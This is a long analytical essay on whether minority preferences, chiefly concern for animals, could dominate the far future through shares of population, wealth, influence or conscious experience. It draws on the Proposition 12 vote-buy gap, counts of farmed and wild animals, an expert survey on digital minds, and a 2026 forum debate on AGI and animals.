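# Whether minority preferences can dominate long-run outcomes through shares of population, wealth or experience

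## What it means for a preference to carry weight in the long run

Some preferences have little effect on the world today, either because few people hold them or because the many who do would give up almost nothing for them. Philosophers and economists who write about the distant future ask whether such preferences could still decide much of what happens, or account for most of what anyone experiences, once societies are far richer than today's and can create new kinds of minds. Expectations about how good that future will be depend partly on the answer, because many moral causes look hopeless if one only counts their supporters.

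Concern for animals is weak in both ways, which makes it a useful test case. Few people are devoted to it. When Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 US adults in July 2026, 5% called themselves vegetarian and 2% vegan; in 1999 the vegetarian figure was 6%. *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2026) reports similar results from a poll that asked people what they never eat, with 5% never eating meat or fish and 3% eating no animal products. Grocery purchases suggest a lower share. In *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, Woolley (2026) and two co-authors followed a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 US households and found that the share buying no animal products in a given month rose from 0.5% in 2004 to 1.3% at the end of 2019. None of these figures measures devotion to animals directly, since some people give up meat for their health or religion, and a household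 that bought no animal products may have eaten them in restaurants. Still, a few per cent seems the right order of magnitude for the share of people devoted to animals.

Many more people care slightly about farmed animals. Platt's *New polling shows farm animal welfare is a mainstream political concern* describes a survey of 2,050 UK adults, commissioned by his own campaign group, in which 87% said that protecting farmed animals is important. Agreeing with that statement requires no sacrifice, so it is more informative that only one in six respondents put farm animal welfare among the five highest priorities for government.

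Animals have no say in what happens to them, which depends entirely on what people want and how much those preferences count. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long run, uses chickens as an example. Much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups protested, organised and argued for themselves, and chickens can do none of this.

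### Four ways to count

The population share of a preference is the fraction of all individuals who hold it, so a vegetarian nurse and a vegetarian billionaire count equally toward it.

They do not add the same amount to its resource share, which is the fraction of wealth, energy or matter that the holders control. The world's billionaires number a few thousand and own about $16 trillion between them, by the figure in Forethought's 2025 essay. If a handful of them took up the cause of farmed fish, the resource share of that cause would jump while its population share barely moved. (Energy and matter belong in the definition because prices may be a poor guide to who controls what in a society that builds on the scale of planets.)

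A preference's influence share is the fraction of actual decisions it determines, regardless of how many people hold it or how wealthy they are. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. A few museums and sentimental owners refuse to sell, but he gets most of the coins with a tiny share of the world's wealth because hardly anyone else wants them as much. His influence share over who owns the Caesar coins is close to 100%. A preference can also have less influence than its holders' resources would suggest, as when a rich minority loses what it values most because a majority that sees no point in it votes to ban it.

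Influence is the hardest of the four to measure. It requires knowing what people would have decided without the preference. It also requires a way to count decisions, since the fate of some old coins and the abolition of cages for hens are each "one decision" in some sense. Overall figures for influence will therefore be rough, and it is usually safer to assess one decision at a time.

The experience share is the fraction of all conscious experience that belongs to a kind of being, or that exists because of a given preference. Chickens, for example, own nothing and have no vote, but people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, their share of the world's experience is considerable. Because farmers breed them only to meet demand, all of that experience also counts towards the experience share of the human preference for cheap meat and eggs,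 though few people with that preference meant to create a large population of birds.

### A small society of 1,000

A model society of 1,000 people, each with one unit of resources, makes the differences easier to track. Ten of them are devoted to animal welfare and would spend everything they can spare on it. The other 990 would rather animals did well, but they put nearly everything else in their lives first. The model also includes animals, which own nothing and have no vote.

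The ten hold a minority preference, meaning one that a small part of the population holds strongly. Its population share and its resource share are both 1%. The 990 hold a modest preference, meaning one that many people share but each weighs lightly against other wants. If each of the 990 would part with a hundredth of a unit for the animals, they would give 9.9 units in total, almost exactly what the ten could give if they gave all they had. Measured this way, the two preferences are about the same size, but they can lead to very different results depending on whether people express them by shopping, voting or bargaining.

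The best evidence comes from comparing egg sales with California's 2018 vote on Proposition 12, a ballot initiative that required cage-free housing for every hen laying eggs for sale in the state. It passed with 63% of the vote. Yet Woolley notes that only about 25% of consumers were buying cage-free eggs at the time, although shops already stocked them for about a dollar more a dozen. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, measure the share of eggs sold rather than the share of consumers and get a lower figure, about 14%.

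The society of 1,000 can illustrate their explanation. Suppose everyone buys a dozen eggs, cage-free eggs cost $1 extra, and each of the 990 would pay a fifth of a cent to get one dozen out of caged production, no matter who eats it. A shopper from this group would have to pay $1 for a change she values at a fifth of a cent, so she buys caged eggs, and only the other ten people pay the premium. A ban would also cost her $1, but it would convert all 990 caged dozens at once, which is worth $1.98 to her, so she votes for it. The ban passes by 1,000 votes to none, even though cage-free eggs had only 1% of the market.

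In the model of Vukina and colleagues, a person buys the better eggs if her concern per dozen exceeds the price premium, and supports the ban if her concern exceeds the premium divided by the number of dozens the ban would convert. In a large market that second threshold is close to zero, so nearly anyone who cares at all will support the ban.

Woolley estimated this gap in dollars. He compared the vote in 19,061 California precincts with the price rise that egg buyers in each could expect, using price differences caused by supermarket chains' stocking decisions rather than local taste. Fewer people voted yes where the measure would cost them more, and he used the size of that effect to estimate what voters were willing to pay. The median shopper would pay 11 cents extra for a cage-free dozen, against an average markup of $1.06. The median voter valued the measure at about $20 a year, about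 $17 of which was for the change in how all the hens live rather than for the eggs she ate herself.

These figures may not be fully reliable, because one vote almost never decides a referendum, so people can vote yes to express a sentiment without thinking about the cost. But support fell where the cost was higher, so plenty of voters probably did think about it. Vukina and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment by Paul and co-authors that found no support for the idea that people vote for a public good they will not buy alone. It found some support for other explanations, including that shoppers wrongly believe their eggs are already cage-free. Such confusion may well explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because the two kinds of egg sat on the same shelves at visibly different prices.

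So a single-issue vote can turn a modest preference into a decision that the market would never produce. It does much less for a minority preference. Had the 990 cared a quarter as much, the ban would have been worth about 50 cents to each of them against a cost of $1, and it would have lost by 990 to 10 however passionately the ten felt. The real Proposition 12 did not need the devoted at the polls either. If 5% of the voters were vegetarian and every one of them voted yes, the measure would still have passed comfortably without them. (Somebody did have to draft it and campaign for it, which is not a job for people who care slightly.)

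Elections between candidates are different because each vote covers many issues, and voters who care intensely about one issue may choose a candidate based on that issue alone. Hill's *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) models this and finds that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority even when they know that a less intense majority wants the opposite. Hill argues that they do this because they can be more certain of winning the votes of people who care intensely. At other times they side with the majority, depending on the size and intensity of the two groups. In the British survey, 43% said that a commitment to farm animal welfare would make them more likely to support a party and 5% said it would make them less likely, but respondents did not have to weigh it against taxes or hospitals, as they would in an election.

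Bargaining suits the minority best. Each of the ten has enough reason to open negotiations and something to offer, and what they must pay depends on what the others would lose. In the egg example, compensating 990 people for nearly a dollar each would cost every devoted person about $99 per round of shopping. A deal can be cheap where the majority hardly minds. The 990 people with the modest preference face a free-rider problem, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies to goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. Each person would rather pay a share than go without, but would most like the others to pay. Left to themselves, the 990 may never pool their 9.9 units.

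### What "dominate" can mean

A preference's dominance in the long run can mean that its holders control most resources, that it accounts for most experience, or that it settles one particular question. Any of these can happen without the others. One group might own 99% of all matter and turn it into monuments, which feel nothing, while a much smaller group fills its 1% with living beings, so that the smaller group's preference accounts for most experience. Californian voters settled how farmers may house hens whose eggs are sold in the state, though Woolley estimates that the typical voter valued the result at less than the price of a restaurant meal for two.

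Which of these matters depends on one's goal. Someone who wants to end factory farming needs society to decide that question their way, and need not care who owns distant galaxies. Someone who wants there to be as much happy animal life as possible cares about experience, and perhaps about resources as a means to it. Even if patient people end up owning most wealth, that won't help hens unless those people also care about hens.

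That contrast leads to a distinction about preferences themselves. A preference is satiable if its further satisfaction is worth less and less as more resources go to it, and linear if twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Forethought's 2026 essay gives a person both kinds. The worth of food, shelter and comfort grows with the square root of what she spends on them, while a linear good (simulated copies of herself, in their example) is worth 0.025 for every unit spent. With those numbers:

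- Satiable: 100 units are worth 10, and 10,000 units are worth 100.
- Linear: 100 units are worth 2.5, and 10,000 units are worth 250.

When a person's resources grow a hundredfold, the satiable good becomes ten times as valuable and the linear good a hundred times as valuable. The linear good was worth much less than the satiable good before the increase and is worth much more after it, although the person's preferences have not changed.

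Selfish preferences can be linear and moral ones satiable, as Forethought's 2025 essay points out. A person may value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more galaxies simply to own them. Concern for animals can be satiable or linear. The wish to see every cage emptied is satiable, because once the last cage is empty, more resources can't satisfy it any further. The wish for as many flourishing animals as the universe can hold has no such end point.

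### How the small preference might grow

The ten devoted people begin with 1% of everything, and the 990 with a concern too faint to show up in their shopping. There are several ways in which either preference might come to count for more:

- The ten could spend their resources on creating experience so efficiently that their 1% yields more of it than the other 99%.
- Everyone could become so rich that the 990 run short of better uses for their next unit and start to spend it on animals.
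- The 990 could commit one another, by taxes or by contract, to pay for something that none of them would pay for alone.
- The ten could buy concessions from people who lose little by making them.
- If the ten save while the others spend, their part of all wealth will grow.
- They could have more children who share their concern or, if conscious minds can one day run on computers, make more copies of themselves.

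Any of these gains could also disappear. Resources that go to animals are unavailable for growth, so competitors who care only about growth might displace the ten. The ten's descendants or copies might also come to want something else.

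## Who has the experiences and who decides about them

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, and the United Nations (2024) projects one of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. On either forecast, the population grows by less than a third and then stops growing, so any larger change in who has the world's experiences will have to come from non-human minds.

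Farmed land animals outnumber people nearly four to one at any given time. Our World in Data estimates that about 23 billion of them, or 74%, live on factory farms, which implies about 31 billion in all. Campaigners often quote bigger numbers because they count deaths over a year. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) adds up UN data to get 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, up 1.85% in a year when the human population grew by 0.87%. A chicken raised for meat lives about seven weeks, so a farmer can fill the same shed several times a year.

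Farms hold more finfish at any time than they slaughter in a year, because many fish take more than a year to grow and many die before slaughter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, estimates that farms slaughter about 134 billion finfish a year and hold about 223 billion at any time (the plausible range is 180 to 265 billion). Farms also hold about 230 billion shrimps and a combined 38 billion black soldier flies and mealworms. The number of these insects could reach 417 billion by 2033, although the organisation's forecast ranges from 112 billion to 1.7 trillion, depending mostly on whether insect farming becomes profitable.

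All of these numbers are small compared with the number of wild animals. Browning and Veit (2022), in *Longtermism and Animals*, use round figures of 10^11 vertebrates on land and 10^15 in the ocean, or more than 100,000 for every human. Estimates of the number of insects usually lie between 10^18 and 10^19, or at least a hundred million per person.

Shares of experience should be based on the number of animals alive at any time, since an animal that lives for seven weeks has seven weeks of experience. This number is easily confused with deaths per year. Browning and Veit write that almost 75% of land vertebrates live in agricultural systems, apparently because they compared the number slaughtered in a year with the number of animals alive at one moment. With 31 billion farmed land animals alive, the share is about a third at most.

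### Heads, neurons and capacity for welfare

Few people believe that a mealworm has as much experience as a human, but a head count weights every mind equally. Two common alternatives are to count neurons and to estimate each animal's capacity for welfare, meaning how good or bad its life can be compared with a person's.

The table below applies all three to the populations above. It uses neuron counts of 86 billion for a person, 220 million for every farmed land animal (a chicken's figure), 10 million for every fish (a zebrafish's) and 140,000 for every insect (a fruit fly's). The capacity weights are 0.3 of a human's for a farmed land animal, 0.05 for a fish and 0.01 for an insect. These weights are only illustrative, because no instrument measures capacity.

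| Group | Alive at any time | Total neurons (humans = 1) | Total capacity for welfare (humans = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.2 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Farmed land animals | 31 billion | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Farmed finfish | 223 billion | 0.003 | 1.4 |
| Wild vertebrates (nearly all fish) | 10^15 | 14 | 6,100 |
| Wild insects | 10^18 | 200 | 1.2 million |

Humans are the smallest group by headcount. They have more neurons in total than any group of farmed animals, and roughly eighty times as many as farmed land animals and farmed fish combined. Measured by capacity for welfare, these three groups are about level, so a modest change in the weights could put any of them ahead of the other two. Wild fish and insects rank higher on every measure, although the neuron estimate for wild fish is shaky. If the typical ocean fish has a tenth as many neurons as a zebrafish, which is possible because many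 are larvae, wild fish and humans have roughly the same total number of neurons.

People can check neuron counts, but using them to measure experience assumes that twice the neurons means twice the experience, and it is hard to say why that should be true of pain in particular. In the forum essay *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?*, Rowe (2020) complains that people who rely on brain measures rarely explain why moral importance should follow them, and that many of these measures would not rank humans highest. He adds that an animal that is bad at solving problems might need stronger pain to learn what to avoid, which he admits is speculation, though the opposite view is speculative too.

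Estimates of capacity try to answer the right question directly, but they involve much more guesswork. They usually combine two discounts. The first, which Rowe accepts, is for the chance that the animal feels nothing. If he is certain that a person has welfare, 95% sure that his dog does and 50% sure that a fish does, a room with one of each contains an expected 2.45 beings whose welfare counts. The second, which he doubts, is for a narrower range of feeling, so that a dog whose best and worst moments are a tenth as intense as a human's would count a tenth as much.

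Disagreement about the weights matters less for wild animals than for farmed ones. People would together have more capacity for welfare than ocean vertebrates only if the average fish counted for less than about 1/120,000 of a person. The easiest way to accept so low a weight is to believe that fish feel nothing. It is hard for someone who thinks fish feel something to arrive at that weight through small adjustments.

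### Why experience brings no influence

On these numbers, wild fish may have most of all vertebrate experience, but their share of influence is zero. Animals affect human decisions as weather does. For example, a farmer may respond to a swarm of locusts by spraying it, but he gives no weight to what the locusts want.

Since animals count only through what people want, the importance of a preference about animals depends partly on how many animals there are. For example, in the previous section's society of 1,000, the 990 mildly concerned people would give a total of 9.9 units of resources. Suppose they can pool these resources, and that turning a bad animal life into a good one costs 0.0001 units.

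In one future the society lives alongside 99,000 animals, which make up 99% of all minds. The 9.9 units are exactly enough to give every animal a good life. In another future there are only 10 animals, about 1% of all minds. The same people care just as much, but giving all 10 a good life takes only a thousandth of a unit. Their concern determines the quality of life of 99% of all minds in the first future and about 1% in the second, although everyone's preferences, wealth and votes are the same in both.

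The effect does not grow forever if helping each animal takes resources. With 9.9 million animals, the 9.9 units would still help only 99,000 of them. But some decisions take the same resources however many animals they affect. For example, if the society is choosing whether to stock an empty planet with wildlife, leaving it empty takes the same resources whether a thousand animals would have lived there or a quadrillion. A weak preference could settle such a decision for an enormous number of minds, provided nobody has a stronger opposing preference.

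### Will most future experience belong to animals?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and its supporters usually argue from the number of people who could live then. Browning and Veit reply that the same reasoning applies to animals. One of the low estimates they cite for the number of future humans, over all time to come, is 10^15, which is also their estimate of the number of vertebrates in the ocean today.

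The philosopher Tarsney left animals out of his calculations and suggested that including them would probably change the results by no more than one or two orders of magnitude. Browning and Veit disagree. With the illustrative weights in the table, wild vertebrates alone would add nearly four orders of magnitude. Browning and Veit also reject the idea that animals will soon be scarce. Factory farming may end, but they see no sign that it will without more effort than people are making now. An extinction crisis reduces the number of species but not necessarily the number of animals, because pests and insects may thrive.

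Rowe asked how heavily one would have to discount animals for humans to outweigh them. His most cautious case excludes all invertebrates except squid, octopuses and their relatives, and discounts the remaining animals for both doubtful sentience and lower moral weight. Even then, it would take about 1.6 trillion humans to match the animals alive now. People make up less than 0.5% of the weighted total, so his weights for animals would have to be about 200 times too high for humans and animals to count equally. At no more than 10 billion people per planet, reaching 1.6 trillion would take some 160 planets, all without animals. Rowe accepts neither longtermism nor total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. He was asking what people who accept both should conclude.

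These arguments are strong as long as humans and animals share one planet, but weaker for space settlements. Browning and Veit concede that there is "no simple reply" to the objection that settlers might leave animals behind, but they suggest that settlers might farm animals for protein or terraform planets (give them breathable atmospheres and living ecosystems). Rowe thinks any settlement large enough to hold trillions of people would probably contain animals too.

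Several readers of Rowe's essay objected that he was comparing the wrong populations. One argued that machines survive interstellar travel far better than animals do, and that settlers who can make meat without a whole animal and walk through a virtual forest have no practical reason to bring animals along. If the settlers count as human at all, they will more likely be emulated minds running on computers. Another reader expected that most future sentience would be neither human nor animal. There is enough energy to support it, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth and plants use less than 1% of that. Digital minds might also need less energy per unit of experience than any evolved animal, as the next section discusses.

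Rowe answered first that people who ignore the suffering of wild animals might go on to simulate those animals, suffering included. Rowe's second answer was that if the case for putting humans first depends on vast numbers of digital minds, longtermists should say so openly, since they discuss only ordinary human populations in much of their academic writing. The second point seems right. It is also a large concession, because whether animals dominate then depends on whether anyone builds digital minds and how many.

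### What experts expect of digital minds

The most direct evidence on that question is a survey by Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, conducted in February and March 2025. The 67 respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Each respondent gave probabilities and explained them in writing. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

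The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create one at some point. The median estimates by date were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created no later than 2040, and to estimate how long it would take all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

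| Humans matched | Median answer | Mean answer, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are so much higher because a minority expected growth to take centuries or longer. Those who expected it to be fast pointed out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever makes the first digital mind will be able to run many copies straight away. One respondent assumed that a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, 10^15 operations a second. A trillion digital minds would then need 10^27 operations a second, and the respondent thought that much computing power might well exist by the time the first one is made. Others expected shortages of energy or capital, bans, or too little demand for digital minds.

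If digital minds matched a trillion humans in ten years, they would be close to Rowe's most cautious figure for all animals on Earth, 1.6 trillion. They would still be far behind wild vertebrates, which the illustrative weights put at 50 trillion human equivalents, and even further behind insects. But at the pace the median answers imply, the total for digital minds would grow a thousandfold in a few years.

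These medians should be read with some caution because they are conditional on someone having built a digital mind by 2040. That condition favours fast growth, since digital minds are probably not very hard to build in a world where it holds. Caviola and Saad also recruited through networks of people who already took the subject seriously, and they warn that such people are likely overrepresented. On timing, though, their sample agreed with a larger survey of AI researchers that they cite, which also put even odds at 2050. Caviola and Saad's survey may also understate the digital population because it left out minds with less capacity than a human's. One respondent expected such minds to match humanity's total within a year or two of appearing.

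Digital minds will probably have most of the experiences in a future that contains many of them, and animals will probably have most of them otherwise. Both futures seem likely enough to consider.

### What concern for animals is about

Concern for animals might govern little of the future if animals have only a small share of all experience. If animals had 1% of it and digital minds had the other 99%, the preference of someone who cares about birds and mammals specifically would cover at most 1% of experience, while the preference of someone who cares about whatever can suffer would cover all of it. Today these two people might agree completely about how hens should be treated, so neither their shopping nor their votes in a referendum on eggs would show which preference each of them holds.

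The evidence suggests most people today are closer to the first woman. In a 2026 essay, Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research organisation Wild Animal Initiative, reviewed surveys and found that people have some moral concern for both farmed and wild animals, but much less for "pests" such as rats and for creatures they find hard to relate to, such as flies. He also found some support for helping wild animals in narrow ways, but he doubts this would extend to large interventions for the animals' own sake. If insects are sentient, ordinary concern for animals already leaves out most of the sentience on Earth.

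People who care about sentience also have to recognise it. Someone who wants nothing to suffer, but is sure that software cannot, will treat a suffering program like any other software. Caviola and Saad's respondents broadly expected the public to underestimate how much welfare digital minds are capable of. They thought moderate support for basic protection from harm might emerge within a decade of the first digital mind, but expected support for full civil rights to remain limited. Which beings a preference against suffering protects therefore depends on factual beliefs about sentience as well as moral beliefs, and the factual beliefs may be wrong for a long time.

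Many people who say they love animals care mainly about nature, meaning species, landscapes and the workings of ecosystems. This preference could have a very large experience share. If people who hold it filled a barren planet with forests and seas, every experience on that planet would exist because of them. But they would not have tried to make those experiences good, and might even object to interfering.

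### The debate of March 2026

Much of this came up in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), held from 23 to 29 March on the motion "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." The forum serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Users marked how far they agreed with the motion, wrote 18 posts and argued in Tremlett's thread *AGI & Animals* (2026). One user, Steven Rouk, saw a slight majority against the motion in the final chart, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap at "mostly agree". Because the voters chose to take part and belong to a movement in which animal welfare is a major cause, their reasons are more useful than the vote totals.

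Some of the disagreement was about what "going well" means. Eckerström Liedholm put the chance that AGI would go well for animals, if it went well for humans, at about 30%. He counted it as going well for humans if they ended up no worse off than now, but as going well for animals only if they had more good experience than bad and were clearly better off than today. Other participants set a higher bar for humans. At the *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), a live discussion held during the week, Lee Wall said that a world that had permanently locked in today's values would not count as having gone well for humans. That standard excludes many of the futures that are bad for animals.

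It is unclear whose values an AI would follow. Eckerström Liedholm expects a successful AGI to absorb roughly the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Michael Dickens (2026) recalls that he was once confident that if an AI worked out what people would want on fuller reflection, their values would include concern for everything sentient. He now writes "I don't know what to think", though he still put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70%.

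History supported the pessimists about farming. Several noted that industrial technology has been good for people and terrible for chickens, and that rich countries have built factory farms even as their citizens reported more concern for animals. (A later section looks at income and meat.) The optimists thought this trend would end. Erich Grunewald argued in Tremlett's thread that meat has little room left to become cheaper or tastier while its substitutes have a lot, so people will eventually have to give up almost nothing to act on their better values. Wall put the probability that factory farming will disappear within a century of AGI at more than 85%. Hannah McKay was more doubtful, arguing in a post included in *Best of*, a list of the week's highlights, that AGI would not necessarily solve the problem of growing meat without animals.

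The optimists seem to have the better argument about the very long run, since raising a whole animal to eat part of it is wasteful. But this argument doesn't depend on concern for animals. If it is right, the cost of feed will end animal farming, and the modest preference behind California's egg law will have made little difference except to the timing.

Tristan Katz thought the answer should depend entirely on wild animals, because most animals are wild. Aidan Kankyoku replied that people who settled other planets would be more likely to bring factory farms than nature. Few agreed. Several users said a civilisation that can cross space will not feed itself so inefficiently, and Katz thought settlers would have good reason to bring ecosystems, partly for their effect on the atmosphere.

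People worried more about wild animals being spread to other planets than about anything happening on Earth. A user named Jo put the chance that an AGI hostile to humans would do this at 0.1% or less, and thought a friendly one was at least ten times as likely to. Even a 1% chance of putting Earth's wildlife on a million planets amounts, on average, to 10,000 more Earths of wild animals, which would outweigh any improvement on farms. Jo concluded that an AGI that is good for humans is worse for animals on average, even though it would probably turn out well for them. Jo held this view tentatively, partly because digital minds would probably matter more.

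The conclusion also requires that wild lives are bad on balance, and nobody knows whether they are. Most wild animals come from species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early, and many writers infer that suffering outweighs pleasure in nature. Browning and Veit point out that Ng's influential 1995 paper, which is usually cited for this, contained a calculation error, and that Groff and Ng's 2019 correction found the balance could go either way. If wild lives are good on the whole, the same 1% chance becomes a reason for hope. Jim Buhler voted 0% for the motion but did not think the opposite was true either. He thought so many considerations could reverse the answer that nobody's judgement about it is likely to beat chance.

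One participant in the symposium went further and claimed that the total welfare of animals has never had anything to do with people's moral intentions towards them, and has instead followed land use, which people decide for their own reasons. Another disagreed about the future, arguing that most people feel at least a little sad when hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive, and that with a powerful enough AI they could simply ask for it to stop while keeping nature's beauty and the ecosystem's complexity. The first claim is plausible as history, but until now people who felt sorry for the gazelle could not help it without starving the hyenas.

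## How a small share of resources could produce most experience

If people build digital minds, as most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expect, the amount of future experience will depend less on how animals breed than on what the owners of energy and matter choose to build. Most of those owners may have no interest in creating minds for the minds' own sake. But in 2013 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend), suspected that altruistic preferences would be responsible for most of the future's value even if altruists controlled only 1% of its resources. He also expected altruists to end up with much more than 1%, because they are patient, but his claim about the 1% does not depend on that.

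The argument depends on three premises. Value has to add up across beings, so that twice as many happy people make a world twice as good. Experience created on purpose has to take far fewer resources than the same amount of experience that arises as a by-product. And the owners of the other 99% have to create little of it. Christiano defended the last two by arguing that self-interest leads people to make the world pleasant for themselves, rather than to create as many new people as possible or ensure that those people enjoy their lives. A self-interested future might consist mostly of machinery that feels nothing, or of minds that crave survival but get no joy from it. He admitted that this part was mostly hand-waving.

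### The arithmetic

Call the minority's resource share s. Call its efficiency advantage k, meaning how much experience it gets from a unit of resources compared with what everyone else gets from a unit on average. If the others get 1 from each unit, they produce 1 − s in total and the minority produces sk. The minority's experience share is therefore

sk / (sk + 1 − s).

In the society of 1,000, the ten devoted people own 10 units and everyone else owns 990. If k is 10, the ten produce 100 units of experience against the others' 990, or about 9% of the total. If k is 99, they produce half of the total, and if k is 1,000, they produce 10,000 units, or about 91%. With a tenth of their wealth, the ten would need to be about ten times as efficient, with k at 999 rather than 99, to produce half of all experience.

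Because k compares averages, it also depends on how much the 990 spend on things that feel nothing. Suppose purpose-built minds get 20 times as much experience from a unit of resources as ordinary minds do. If the 990 spend everything on supporting ordinary minds, k is 20 and the ten account for 17% of experience. If the 990 instead spend a tenth of their resources on ordinary minds and the rest on monuments, then k rises to 200 and, with no change in what the ten do, their share of experience rises to 67%.

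### What could make k large

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, though not all nine would give a devoted minority an advantage over its neighbours.

Hardware for a digital mind, for example, will probably become much cheaper than keeping a human brain and body alive, and virtual goods cost less than houses and cars. In one illustration, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. With that 120-fold advantage, the ten devoted people could produce more than half of all experience, provided the other 990 stay in biological bodies. If the 990 also move onto computers, they make the same saving and the advantage disappears.

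Running digital minds faster helps even less because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware. A given stock of hardware therefore yields about the same amount of experience whether it runs a few fast minds or many slow ones. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a single digital mind might still live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

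The design of the minds is more promising. Human pleasure evolved with limits. We enjoy food less as our hunger fades, and boredom dulls whatever we repeat. Our worst pains may also have evolved to be stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. Someone designing a mind could leave out boredom and make its pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. They could also leave out whatever contributes little to awareness. Much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, for instance, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people.

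A self-interested owner could make some of these changes to herself, but as Shulman and Bostrom point out, she might not remain the same person after the radical ones. Someone who creates new minds doesn't have this problem, because there is no existing person to preserve. This difference seems the best reason to think k could be large, because it gives self-interested owners a motive not to copy the minority.

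In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly compare minds designed for welfare with what they call sentient tools, such as robots or simulated people created to do a job that happen to feel something. Any welfare these tools have is incidental, because their designers are trying to get the job done. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think minds designed for welfare would produce so much more of it per unit of resources that a little concern for welfare could outweigh the side effects of widespread indifference.

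Better feelings do not increase the quantity of experience, however, if we measure it in hours. On that measure, k depends only on how efficiently the minority can run a mind, and it may be modest. If we weight each hour by how good it is, as Christiano's claim about value requires, k could be far larger. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one being that gains a lot from resources and many beings that together gain a lot. The formula treats the two cases alike because it counts only the total.

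For people devoted to animals, k depends on what they want to create. If the ten want real forests full of real birds, they must spend resources on soil, water and trees, while neighbours who live on computers get more experience from the same energy. Their k could then be below 1. If they want good lives for anything that can feel, they can build whatever kind of mind is most efficient, which might resemble a very small animal or no animal at all. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be an odd coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most welfare per unit of resources. If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, a vast number of tiny minds would produce the most welfare from the same resources.

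### Nobody has measured k

No one has measured k, and no one can until there are digital minds that people agree are conscious. The case for a large value rests on indirect evidence. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that the value people could get from a unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than the rest, much as a few scientific papers receive most of the citations. In one survey it cites, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Human brains are very alike, so intensity might vary far more across other kinds of mind. This is a reasonable hint that the upper limit on intensity is high, but k also depends on the resources needed to produce each experience, which the survey did not measure.

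Knutsson (2017) raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody can say whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce before deciding what counts as one unit of each. Some philosophers have proposed the smallest difference a subject can notice as the unit of pleasure, but a machine that produced huge numbers of noticeable differences might seem to exploit that definition rather than feel pleasure. Knutsson was discussing comparisons of pleasure with pain, but his objection also applies to k whenever k measures welfare rather than hours.

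Because k is so uncertain, the expected share of experience should be found by averaging the shares that the possible values of k would produce, not by putting the average k into the formula. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 1,999. The ten devoted people would end up with either 1% or 95% of experience, so their expected share is about 48%. Putting the average k of 1,000 into the formula would give 91% instead.

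### What the other owners build

Farmed animals are evidence against the premise that owners who aren't trying to create experience will create little of it. Farmers needed living animals to produce meat, and the owners of a computerised economy might likewise need minds to do their work.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) describes how a civilisation that used most of its star's energy for computing could create an enormous amount of experience even if very little of its software felt anything. The essay gives several possible sources of this experience. Scientists might simulate evolution on many planets, including all the animals that die soon after birth. AI systems at war might simulate battles in detail to plan them. Routine learning programs might resemble the pain circuits in our brains closely enough to suffer. Even an AI whose only goal was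 to make paperclips would need robots and engineers to run its factories. The essay gives a chance of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, an estimate that leaves out happiness.

If by-products are that plentiful, k might not be far above 1, and 1% of the resources would then produce about 1% of the experience. Whether by-products will be that plentiful depends on whether useful software has to be sentient, which nobody knows. If software can be useful without being sentient, owners have no reason to spend resources on feelings they don't need, and Christiano's premise looks much more plausible.

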